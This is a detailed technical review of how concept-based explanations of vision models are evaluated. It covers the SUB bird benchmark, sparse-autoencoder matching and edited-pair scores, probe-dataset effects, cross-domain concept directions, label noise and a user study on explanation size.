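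The most informative test compares two images that differ in only one attribute. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) point out in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that photographs can only approximate this, since even a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 usually differ in style and stroke width. They paired images whose representations were close, which assumes that the representation already measures similarity in everything except the concept. The driving simulator that Theodoridis and colleagues used gives nearly exact pairs, but only of things it can draw. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate whole datasets in which researchers control the concepts and the quality of the labels. This lets researchers tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data, but testing existing bird models still requires realistic images of birds.

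### How SUB gives a bird an attribute its species lacks

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests concept bottleneck models on generated images of birds with one unusual attribute. A prompt alone often fails to produce such an image, because a generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generate two images from the same random noise, for example one of a cardinal with a spotted breast like a brown thrasher's and one of a brown thrasher with a spotted breast. Their generator, FLUX, removes a little predicted noise at each step. They average the two noise predictions where the predictions are similar and leave the rest unchanged. The share they average falls from 100% to zero over the steps, so the images begin with a common layout and end as two separate birds. They keep only the cardinal image.

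Much of the work was filtering. Bader and colleagues began with 33 species for which a bird classifier recognised all 20 of FLUX's trial images. They added 45 candidate attributes that InternVL-2.5, a vision-language model, could identify in CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. For each of the 1,485 combinations, they generated 500 images and kept the 50 for which InternVL's confidence in the new attribute was highest. They dropped combinations in which fewer than 50 images passed. People then checked 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were correct in less than 90% of those images, along with individual combinations that had failed.

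The final benchmark has 38,400 images, covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations. The 45 concepts mentioned in the paper's abstract are the candidates. Concept bottleneck models usually learn 112 attributes, which include only 17 of the benchmark's 32, so their scores cover only those 17.

### What counts as chance on SUB

Each model gets two scores. One is how often it detects the new attribute, and the other is how often it correctly reports that the species' usual attribute is gone. In this table, class-level labels are the majority-vote labels described earlier, and the last column is the plain average of the two SUB scores:

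| Model | All attributes, CUB photographs | New attribute detected | Old attribute reported absent | Average on SUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| Independent bottleneck, class-level labels | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Joint bottleneck, class-level labels | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Independent bottleneck, image-level labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
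| Joint bottleneck, image-level labels | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| One network per concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Human annotators | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

CEM does best on the new attribute, though it was not among the models that reached about 97% on ordinary photographs. The two class-level bottlenecks drop the most, from about 97% to 41% and 34%.

Bader and colleagues stress that every model did worse on the new attribute than the 50% expected from a coin flip. That comparison is harsh because the right answer is always "yes", so a model that always answers "no" scores 0% and one that always answers "yes" scores 100%, whatever the image shows. The networks trained one concept at a time almost always answered "no". The average of the two scores is easier to interpret, because a coin flip or any constant answer gives 50%.

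A model that identifies the species and predicts its usual attributes gets an average of 0%, because it misses the new attribute and still predicts the old one. By this measure, the class-level bottlenecks are slightly biased towards the species' usual attributes, but they are far from relying on species alone. Their scores may be partly due to generated birds that don't look like their intended species. Annotators found the bird recognisable in more than half of the images for 27 of the 33 species, and in more than 90% for only ten. A model that mistakes a generated bird for a species that naturally has the new attribute would get credit for detecting that attribute.

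CEM's average of 66.5% suggests that it responds to the visible attribute, but other researchers got a much lower score when they retrained it. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of concept bottleneck model, including CEM, three times each. The models scored between 28% and 34% on the new attribute and between 50% and 61% on the old one. CEM scored 32.6% and 52.3%, an average of about 42%, and none of the six averages reached 50%. Five of the six models predicted 95% or 96% of the concepts correctly on CUB, so conventional accuracy did not reveal the problem.

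The human score shows that the answers are visible in the pictures, but it is high partly because Bader and colleagues had already removed the attributes that people found unconvincing. The annotators also chose from all the options for a body part, such as every crown colour, while the bottleneck models answered yes or no.

Bader and colleagues used multiple choice for CLIP and similar models, with "none" as an extra option. Random guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time, the average of 1 divided by the number of options. EVA-CLIP, the best of these models, picked it 46.8% of the time, which is close to CEM's 45.7% but five times chance. These models still picked the species' usual attribute 18% to 27% of the time, two to three times chance, so they too seem to use the species.

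### Ranking the old attribute against the new one

Comparing the scores of the two attributes also avoids the problem of constant answers. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three models on SUB images. A single network that read all attributes from the whole bird scored the new attribute higher in 44.4% of images. Separate readers, each given a crop around one region of the body, did so in 55.9%, and a model with a learned prototype for each attribute did so in 60.1%.

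The prototype model ranked the substituted attribute first most often in the generated images, but it also did so in 31.6% of the real photographs, where that attribute is absent, compared with 13.9% for the separate readers. If real and generated birds are otherwise comparable, giving the bird the new attribute raised the rate by about 28 percentage points for the prototype model and 42 for the separate readers.

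Ngo and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of cartoon birds in which each of 50 classes is a unique combination of five parts, to look for the cause of such errors. They trained on 40 classes and tested on the other ten, which combined familiar parts in new ways. A network that predicted all five parts from the whole image identified each part with at least 94% accuracy in familiar classes, but identified tails with only 26% accuracy in new ones. The accuracy of separate models that each saw only one part stayed at 98% or above.

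Ngo and colleagues tested whether the joint network inferred parts from each other, using images with unusual combinations of parts, such as a beak with a tail it doesn't usually go with. They measured how often the network reported the tail that usually goes with that beak, first with the beak visible and then with it hidden. Hiding the part lowered this rate by an average of 5.5 percentage points for the joint network and did not lower it for the separate readers. This is direct evidence that one part influences the reading of another. The figure probably understates the influence, because the parts still visible can suggest the same familiar class.

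Separate readers only partly solve the problem. They require part locations for training, and a single reader for the head can still confuse attributes within the head. With a score of 55.9% on SUB, many errors also remain.

### Sparse autoencoders

SUB tests the outputs of models that were trained on named concepts. Most networks have no such outputs, and their individual units often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a network represents more features than it has units, so each feature is a direction across many units and the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites a representation x as a longer list z in which most entries are zero:

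z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b.

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is a latent, the number of latents is the dictionary size, and each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes to x̂, the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (a penalty on active latents).

The versions differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. TopK keeps the K largest entries for each image. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of images, so a complicated image can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns a small dictionary nested inside larger ones.

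Sparse autoencoders are trained without reference to concepts that people would name, and reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee that they find such concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequently active ones.

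Reconstruction can also lose useful information. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP's image vectors with three kinds of reconstruction and had CLIP identify the 200 bird species in CUB without further training. For the smaller of two CLIP models, accuracy fell from 51.8% to between 47.5% and 49.4%.

### Matching latents to bird attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) reversed INVERT's search for unit labels by starting with a concept and looking for a combination of latents that matches it. They trained autoencoders on the summary vectors that CLIP and DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, produce for the images in CUB and COCO. They counted a latent as on for an image if its activation was above zero.

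The simplest match for an attribute is the single latent with the highest F1. But an autoencoder may split one attribute among several latents, for instance one for striped sparrows and another for striped woodpeckers. Klotz and colleagues therefore developed Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a small group of latents:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all images that have the attribute.
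2. Find the latent that best matches the images still on the list.
3. Join it to the group by logical OR, so the group is on for an image if any of its latents is on.
4. If the F1 between the group and the original labels has not risen, discard the new latent and stop.
5. Otherwise keep it, remove the images it covers from the list, and return to step 2. By default a group has at most three latents.

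Take six images, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| | Images 1 to 6 | F1 with the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 111000 | – |
| Latent one | 110000 | 0.80 |
| Latent two | 001001 | 0.40 |
| Latent three | 010000 | 0.50 |
| One OR two | 111001 | 0.86 |
| One OR three | 110000 | 0.80 |

Latent one comes first, because it is on for two of the three images with the attribute and for no others. Latent two covers the remaining one, image 3, but is also on for image 6, which lacks the attribute. Together they have a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1, so their F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 1 / 1.75, or 0.86. Latent two stays because this is higher than the 0.80 for latent one alone. Latent three has a better individual F1 than latent two, but it adds no images that latents one and two don't already cover. This is why taking the latents with the best individual scores works badly.

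For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend F0.5, a version of F1 that favors precision, because latents added later can make up for low recall but cannot remove a false positive. MATCHScore is the F1 of the finished groups, averaged over all attributes. The printed formula joins latents with AND, apparently by mistake, since the algorithm uses OR.

Combining latents with OR limits what the method can find. Klotz and colleagues motivate OR with the example of a "striped belly", which an autoencoder splits into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. Detecting a striped belly would require both latents to be on, but OR also accepts a striped wing or a plain belly. The method is better suited to an attribute split among kinds of birds than to one split into a pattern and a body part. In one of their examples, the latents matched to orange upperparts were also on for birds with orange underparts.

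Larger dictionaries have more latents that could match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by matching latents from untrained autoencoders of each size to attributes. The chance score rose steadily from 128 latents to 4,096, and they subtracted it before comparing sizes.

Groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did, but on CUB with CLIP, all four kinds of autoencoder still scored well below linear probes trained on the same vectors. This is expected because a probe learns a weight for every input from the labels, while matching only chooses up to three latents. Work on language models suggests that the gap isn't limited to bird images. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found no advantage for latents over ordinary probing methods across more than 100 datasets. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with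 known features, linear probes had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. A probe is the better choice for someone who already has labels and only wants to predict the attribute.

### The edited pairs in synCUB and synCOCO

A latent can match the labels for "spotted breast" because it responds to thrushes, which often have spotted breasts, rather than to the spots themselves. SUB alone can't distinguish these cases because it has no picture of the same bird before the attribute was changed. Klotz and colleagues made before-and-after pairs by editing real photographs with FLUX.2, a later version of the generator used for SUB.

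Each synCUB pair consists of a photograph of a bird and an edited version in which one attribute replaces another, such as a spotted breast instead of a solid one. The generator received the original photograph and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, with instructions to change that attribute and preserve the bird, its pose and the background. Of 3,063 edited pairs, 2,933 remained after checking, covering 43 attributes.

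Each pair in synCOCO shows an everyday scene before and after one kind of object, such as an umbrella, is removed. Klotz and colleagues removed objects rather than adding them because an added object could look implausible, like a car in a dining room. They generated 9,000 pairs and kept 2,534, which cover 79 of COCO's 80 kinds of object.

### Scoring the change with TAPAScore

TAPAScore stands for Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score. For each pair, it uses the group of latents already matched to the added attribute and computes

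δ(add) = (1 if the group is on after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if it is on before the edit, otherwise 0).

The result is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. δ(rem) is the same calculation for the attribute that the edit removes. Then

TAPAScore = average δ(add) − average δ(rem).

Suppose in 100 pairs the latents for the added attributes switch on 40 times and off 5 times, for an average δ(add) of 0.35. The latents for the removed attributes switch off 30 times and on 10 times, for an average of −0.20. The TAPAScore is then 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added, so the two datasets' scores are not on the same scale. A latent that is always on scores 0, as does a latent that responds only to the species, provided the species is still recognisable after the edit.

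### Untrained autoencoders and random activations

A useful measure should give a much lower score to an autoencoder that has learned nothing. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. MATCHScore was clearly lower in both cases, and TAPAScore was almost zero.

Three existing measures did worse. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other, hardly distinguished the three conditions. FMS, which measures how well latents separate labelled attributes, distinguished them on COCO but not on CUB. CKNNA, which measures whether similar images remain neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. This is possible because a random transformation can preserve distances well without producing any meaningful latents. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that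 the first two measures describe individual latents and were not designed to rate a whole autoencoder.

Passing this check is a minimum requirement. Korznikov and colleagues propose a harder check for language models, in which they fix part of the autoencoder at random values and train the rest. On average, these half-random autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability ratings and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. It would be useful to test whether TAPAScore can distinguish the two kinds of autoencoder on images.

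The untrained autoencoder also does not show how much the vision network contributed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights can get interpretability ratings close to those for the trained model. The equivalent test here would be to train an autoencoder on an untrained copy of CLIP and measure the autoencoder's response to the edited bird images.

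### Large dictionaries that match but don't respond

The best dictionary size depended on the score. For TopK autoencoders on CUB with CLIP, the match with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, even after subtracting the chance score. TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. Latents in the large dictionaries therefore predicted the labels better but responded less when the attribute itself changed.

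Klotz and colleagues conclude that the extra latents are not causally valid. This may be because a large dictionary has room for latents that respond to a single species or a typical scene. In CUB, such a latent would match the labels of many attributes, and editing the breast would not switch it off. In a similar case they show from COCO, the four images that most activated a latent matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, but one had no visible ball. Erasing the ball from a tennis photograph would probably leave this latent on.

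The pattern depends on the type of autoencoder and the network. With CLIP on CUB, the two scores moved together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and JumpReLU's TAPAScore stayed roughly level when matching used groups of latents. On COCO, TAPAScore declined in large dictionaries for every type except Matryoshka, although JumpReLU's fell only at 4,096 latents. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and Matryoshka's TAPAScore on CUB was highest in the largest dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, which is reasonable for CLIP but less clearly supported as a general rule.

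Across all types and sizes, the label-match score and the edited-pair score were positively correlated on synCUB. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents, so label match cannot replace the test on edited pairs either.

### Imperfect edits and the classifiers that check them

These tests assume that each edit changes the intended attribute and nothing else. Klotz and colleagues trained a classifier to flag suspicious pairs. In synCUB, it flagged 54% of all pairs. People reviewed those, and the rest went into the dataset without human review. Annotators later rechecked a sample of flagged and unflagged pairs without knowing which were which, and rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. The original review had removed only 130 pairs, about 8% of those flagged, so it was probably more lenient than the recheck,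 and the error rate among the reviewed pairs may also exceed 10%.

The classifier was even less reliable for synCOCO. People rejected 36% of the pairs it had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there, and accepted 63% of the flagged pairs they reviewed. Since people checked every pair that remained, these errors affect the final dataset less.

A failed edit lowers the scores of perfect and poor detectors alike, so it should have little effect on their ranking. An unintended change is more serious, because a latent may respond to that change and be wrongly scored as detecting the attribute. Some unintended changes are unavoidable because CUB's labels overlap. For example, painting a bird's breast red also makes part of its underparts red.

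Klotz and colleagues checked for side effects by looking at the groups of latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left unchanged. These groups switched on or off in 21% of cases in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. The 21% rate is high for an edit that should change one attribute, though the researchers describe these rates as low. Random switching in both directions cancels out in TAPAScore, so it can't explain the high scores. But the switching does mean that the edited image, the latents, or both are less specific than the design intends.

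Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways that people don't notice. Bader and colleagues compare SUB with real CUB photographs rather than with generated birds that keep their usual attributes, so some of the fall from 97% to 41% could come from the use of generated images. In synCUB, the original is a photograph and only the altered version has gone through the generator. Having the generator redraw a bird without changing any attribute would show how many latents switch because of the generator alone.

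SUB keeps at most a tenth of the images for each combination, chosen by InternVL's confidence, so its new attributes are probably more obvious than those in ordinary photographs. This makes the bottleneck models' errors harder to blame on unclear images. Filtering also narrows the range of attributes in the benchmark. Of the 32 that remain, 27 are colours, four are patterns and one is a shape. Textures and patterns were the hardest to generate, but they would be the most interesting attributes for testing a detector of stripes or spots.

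Neither the matching nor the edited pairs can test attributes that nobody annotated. A latent that responds to wet feathers or to a bird in flight counts as unmatched, however precise it is, because those attributes have no labels. Rare labels cause a similar problem. None of the top images for the latents matched to purple underparts showed this attribute, presumably because CUB has too few examples for the autoencoder to learn from.

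The results for birds may not hold for other things with the same attribute. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 vision networks and compared how the representation changed from "dry" to "wet" in different kinds of picture. Within one kind, the change had a consistent direction in 98% of cases, but a direction found in one kind fitted another better than chance in only 18%. Transfer was much more common for "ancient" and "modern", at 82%. A latent that passes the test for striped birds would also need testing on pairs of striped and plain shirts before anyone could call it a stripe detector.

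## Changing the dataset and asking people

The choice of images and mistakes in their labels can both change a method's results for the same network. Even an explanation unaffected by either is of little use if people can't work with it.

### One network, two probe datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained the same network twice, using a different probe dataset each time. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the datasets were ADE20K, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both datasets have labels for objects and parts, and both belong to Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection.

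They began with a simple explanation, a sparse linear model that predicts the network's output from the concept labels alone. These concepts had the largest weights for four of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
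| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The dog in the corn field probably comes more from the Pascal dataset than from the network. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to be close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

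Next, they used Network Dissection to name 123 units that passed its cut-off on both datasets. According to the main text, 60 of them got very different names, but the full list in the appendix has 69. Unit 239, for example, was named a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal. Some of the other differences are smaller, such as "car" and "bus", or "table" and "wineglass".

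A unit could respond to both pool tables and horses. To check, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up the IoU of both names for each of the 69 units, and only seven units passed the cut-off for both. However, the two datasets use different vocabularies, which weakens this check. ADE20K's labels include "autobus" and "plane", where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane". For 22 of the 69 units, the Pascal name was "bus", "airplane", "tvmonitor" or "pottedplant", and all 22 have an IoU of exactly zero for that name on ADE20K, probably because ADE20K has no label with that name. Some of these units may therefore respond to buses or airplanes in both datasets.

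They also trained classifier vectors, the kind TCAV uses, for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both datasets. The vectors predicted their concepts well, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.09. (The main text gives 0.078, but the 32 values in the appendix average 0.0875.) In a layer of 512 units, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the vectors are only slightly more similar than chance would predict.

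How much this matters depends on how the vector is used. Suppose two units always have the same activation. One classifier might use only unit 1 and another only unit 2. Their vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of zero, yet they give every image the same score. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the concept, but it can change the result of TCAV. If the class score depends on unit 1 and not on unit 2, the first vector would show an influence and the second would show none.

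Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated the most each dataset could explain about the network. They retrained only its last layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. Because it could use all the network's features, they treat these figures as upper limits for an explanation that has only concept labels. The figure was 89.3% for a concept bottleneck model and CUB, where the probe images resemble the training images. They recommend probe datasets similar to the training data, but acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels.

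### One direction or several

Finding a concept vector in one kind of image and trying it on another tests more directly whether the vector generalises. Sonthalia and colleagues did this for ten changes, including "dry" to "wet" and "clean" to "dirty". They divided the images for each change into kinds, which for "clean" and "dirty" included carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. For "two" and "three", the kinds were handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

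Their measure, direction consistency, works as follows:

1. Within one kind, pair each clean image with a dirty one so that the total distance between the paired representations is as small as possible.
2. Subtract the clean representation from the dirty one, which gives a difference vector Δ for each pair.
3. To measure consistency within a kind, compute the cosine between each Δ and the average of all the others, then take the mean.
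4. To measure consistency from kind S to kind S′, compute

   mean over pairs in S′ of cos(Δ, average Δ in S).

5. Repeat the calculation with randomly paired images, and count the result as consistent only if it is significantly higher than this baseline.

Suppose the differences for carpets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and those for kitchens are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). Within each kind, the cosine between the two differences is 0.8. The average for carpets is (3, 0), and its cosines with the two kitchen differences are about 0.32 and −0.32, so the consistency across kinds is 0. The network represents dirt in carpets and dirt in kitchens along separate directions. Training one probe on both kinds might hide this, because all four differences have a positive component along (1, 1).

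The table shows the share of tests, over all 46 networks, in which the direction was consistent:

| Change | Within a kind | Across kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
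| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All tests | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that directions carry over when the visual cue stays the same. For example, a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles appear on both faces and hands, but three raised fingers and a handwritten 3 share no visual cue.

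The near-perfect results within a kind don't necessarily mean that the direction represents dirt. Any systematic difference between the dirty and clean carpets, such as the lighting or the type of room, would tend to produce a consistent direction. Agreement across kinds is better evidence, because carpets and pools are less likely to share the same accidental difference.

Even there, a significant result can be very small. For "two" to "three", a vision transformer trained on class labels had a consistency of 0.45 to 0.59 within kinds. Only 4 of its 12 comparisons across kinds were significant, with consistencies between 0.03 and 0.05. The percentages for different changes also aren't strictly comparable, because the significance threshold gets stricter as the number of kinds grows. "Young to old" had only two kinds, while some others had up to ten.

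Networks trained to match images with text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, transferred best overall. In the CLIP model that Sonthalia and colleagues show in detail, all 12 comparisons for "two" to "three" were significant, with values from 0.08 to 0.29. For "clean" to "dirty", 11 of 12 were significant, compared with only 1 of 12 for the transformer trained on class labels. Captions may help because people use the word "dirty" for both carpets and pools. But transfer can't depend only on captions, because MAE, a network trained without text to fill in hidden parts of images, had values of about 0.6 between kitchens and rooms, while CLIP's were about 0.2.

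Networks with more consistent directions within kinds generally had more consistent directions across kinds too. When Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction from one kind to classify images of another, networks with higher consistency across kinds tended to predict better. They still needed ten labelled images of the new kind to find the midpoint between the two classes.

Someone who wants to probe for "wet" should collect photographs of many kinds of wet things and keep some kinds out of the training set for testing. Testing on more photographs of the kinds used in training would not reveal the problem.

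### How many labels are wrong

A score can change because the images are different or because the labels are wrong. CUB's labels for individual photographs match the majority label for the species only about 82% of the time. The "human" score for CUB photographs in the SUB results is this same figure, not the result of people relabelling the photographs. Most attributes are absent, and agreement is easy in those cases. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual bottleneck models, Bader and colleagues found that when the species label was "yes", the individual label agreed only 57.5% of the time. Hidden body parts probably explain some of the disagreement.

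CelebA has similar problems. Wu and colleagues had two people label the same faces independently, and the two agreed on high cheekbones, pointed noses and oval faces about as often as if they had answered at random. CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate faces, which should have identical labels. Depending on the attribute, between 10 and 860 of these duplicates have contradictory labels.

Agreement between people doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on "no beard" more than 95% of the time, yet an audit suggested that up to 40% of the faces CelebA marks as bearded have no beard. For "mouth slightly open", the researchers estimated that about 20% of the "yes" labels and 2% of the "no" labels were wrong. After correcting the labels, they trained a model more accurate on this attribute than any reported before.

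### What random errors do to an AUC

The effect of such errors is easy to calculate if they are random. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes noisy labels with two numbers. The first, π, is the share of images labelled "yes" that have the attribute, and the second, π′, is the share of images labelled "no" that have it. With perfect labels, π is 1 and π′ is 0.

The measured AUC compares an image labelled "yes" with one labelled "no". If A is the true AUC, there are three possibilities:

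- Both labels are right, with probability π(1 − π′). The "yes" image scores higher with probability A.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability (1 − π)π′. The order is reversed, so the "yes" image scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- Only one label is wrong, so both images have the attribute or both lack it. The "yes" image then scores higher half the time.

Adding these up gives

measured AUC − 0.5 = (π − π′) × (A − 0.5).

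For "mouth slightly open", π is 0.80 and π′ is 0.02, so the factor is 0.78. A perfect detector would have a measured AUC of 0.89, and one with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of 0.85.

Labeling mistakes lower the measured AUC more for rare attributes. Suppose 4% of images show stripes and annotators make a random mistake on 5% of all images. Of every 1,000 images, they would label 38 striped ones and 48 plain ones "striped", so π is only 0.44. A perfect stripe detector would then have a measured AUC of about 0.72.

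Random label errors don't change the ranking of detectors, because they shrink every detector's lead over chance by the same factor. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) derives the same factor for balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) and concludes that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on noisy labels also has the lowest on clean ones. But the differences between detectors also shrink, which makes them harder to distinguish from sampling noise when the test set is limited.

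### Why systematic errors are worse

The calculation assumes that a mislabelled image is otherwise a typical member of its true class. Suppose instead that every closed-mouth smile is wrongly labelled "yes" for "mouth slightly open", and that no other image is. A perfect detector of open mouths still has an AUC of 0.89. But a detector that responds to either an open mouth or a smile agrees with every "yes" label and all but 2% of the "no" labels, so its AUC is 0.99. The labels now favour the wrong detector, and collecting more of them in the same way would make that result look more certain.

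CUB's majority-vote labels cause the same problem because they favour detectors that recognise the species. Researchers could relabel a small random sample by hand and check whether the errors cluster in certain kinds of image, to help show which case applies.

### Training on wrong labels

Label errors also harm models that learn from them. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bottleneck models on CUB after flipping each concept label with a fixed probability:

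| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

A model that always answered "no" might also reach a concept accuracy of around 85.4%, because most of CUB's attribute labels are "no". The last column shows that at 40% noise, the part of the model that turns concepts into species had also learned the wrong relations, so even giving it perfect concepts didn't fix its predictions.

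About 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the loss of accuracy. At 40% noise they averaged 39.6%, compared with 98.6% for the others. Park and colleagues suggest that these concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures rare ones. Noise may also push the model towards answering "no", which would be right for most attributes but wrong for the ones a bird has. That would explain how accuracy on a yes-or-no question could fall below 50%.

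A training method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights raised species accuracy slightly, from 50.4% to 54.2% at 20% noise. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a different loss function preserves concept AUC better than the standard one. Its tests also flip labels at random, so they don't show whether the method protects against systematic errors.

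### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" suggests that the network finds the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. They trained linear probes on features from an ImageNet network to recognise the concepts in Broden and CUB, and checked whether these concepts were harder to recognise than the classes they usually explain.

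They measured average precision, which averages a detector's precision as the threshold drops and the detector finds more of the images with the concept. Precision depends on how common the concept is, so they calculated it as if every concept and class were equally rare. The median average precision was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For CUB, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

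The 2.3% is so low partly because the adjustment treats every CUB attribute as if it appeared in one image out of 200. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the yellow bellies and wrongly flags 10% of the other birds. Its precision is 67% if a fifth of the birds have yellow bellies, but only 4% if one in 200 does. The comparison with species is still meaningful because the adjustment applies to them too, but it isn't quite even. The species scores come from a bottleneck model trained on CUB, while the attribute scores come from linear probes on a network that wasn't. Wrong attribute labels would widen the gap further.

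Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ten scenes with the five most important concepts in an existing method's explanation of each. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder, with scores from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

This is a good reason for suspicion, but not a refutation. A network could combine several unreliable clues to recognise bathrooms better than it recognises any single fixture. For example, if three independent detectors are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. This argument doesn't apply to a concept with a score near zero, because the network can hardly rely on something that nobody can find in its features. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class,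 which would exclude many useful ones.

### How many concepts people can handle

Network Dissection's vocabulary has over a thousand concepts, and bottleneck models for CUB usually have 112. To find out how many concepts people can use, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and ticked the ones they could see. Each of four scenes had a score that changed as they ticked concepts, and participants guessed which scene the network had predicted. A control group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of the concepts.

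| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts present that people found | Predictions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene that scored highest, given the participant's ticks, matched the network's prediction. Random guessing would give 25%. The study used only images for which ticking the concepts correctly would always lead to the right scene, so these groups' wrong answers, more than a third of the total, came from mistakes in recognising concepts.

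The 4.8-point lead over example photographs is too small to show an advantage. Each of those two groups had 25 people, whose results varied widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 8 points. A moderate benefit is still possible.

In a second task, participants chose between simple explanations and longer ones that matched the network more often. Most (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend at most 32. That limit reflects participants' preferences more than their ability, since they already found fewer of the concepts when the list grew from 8 to 16.

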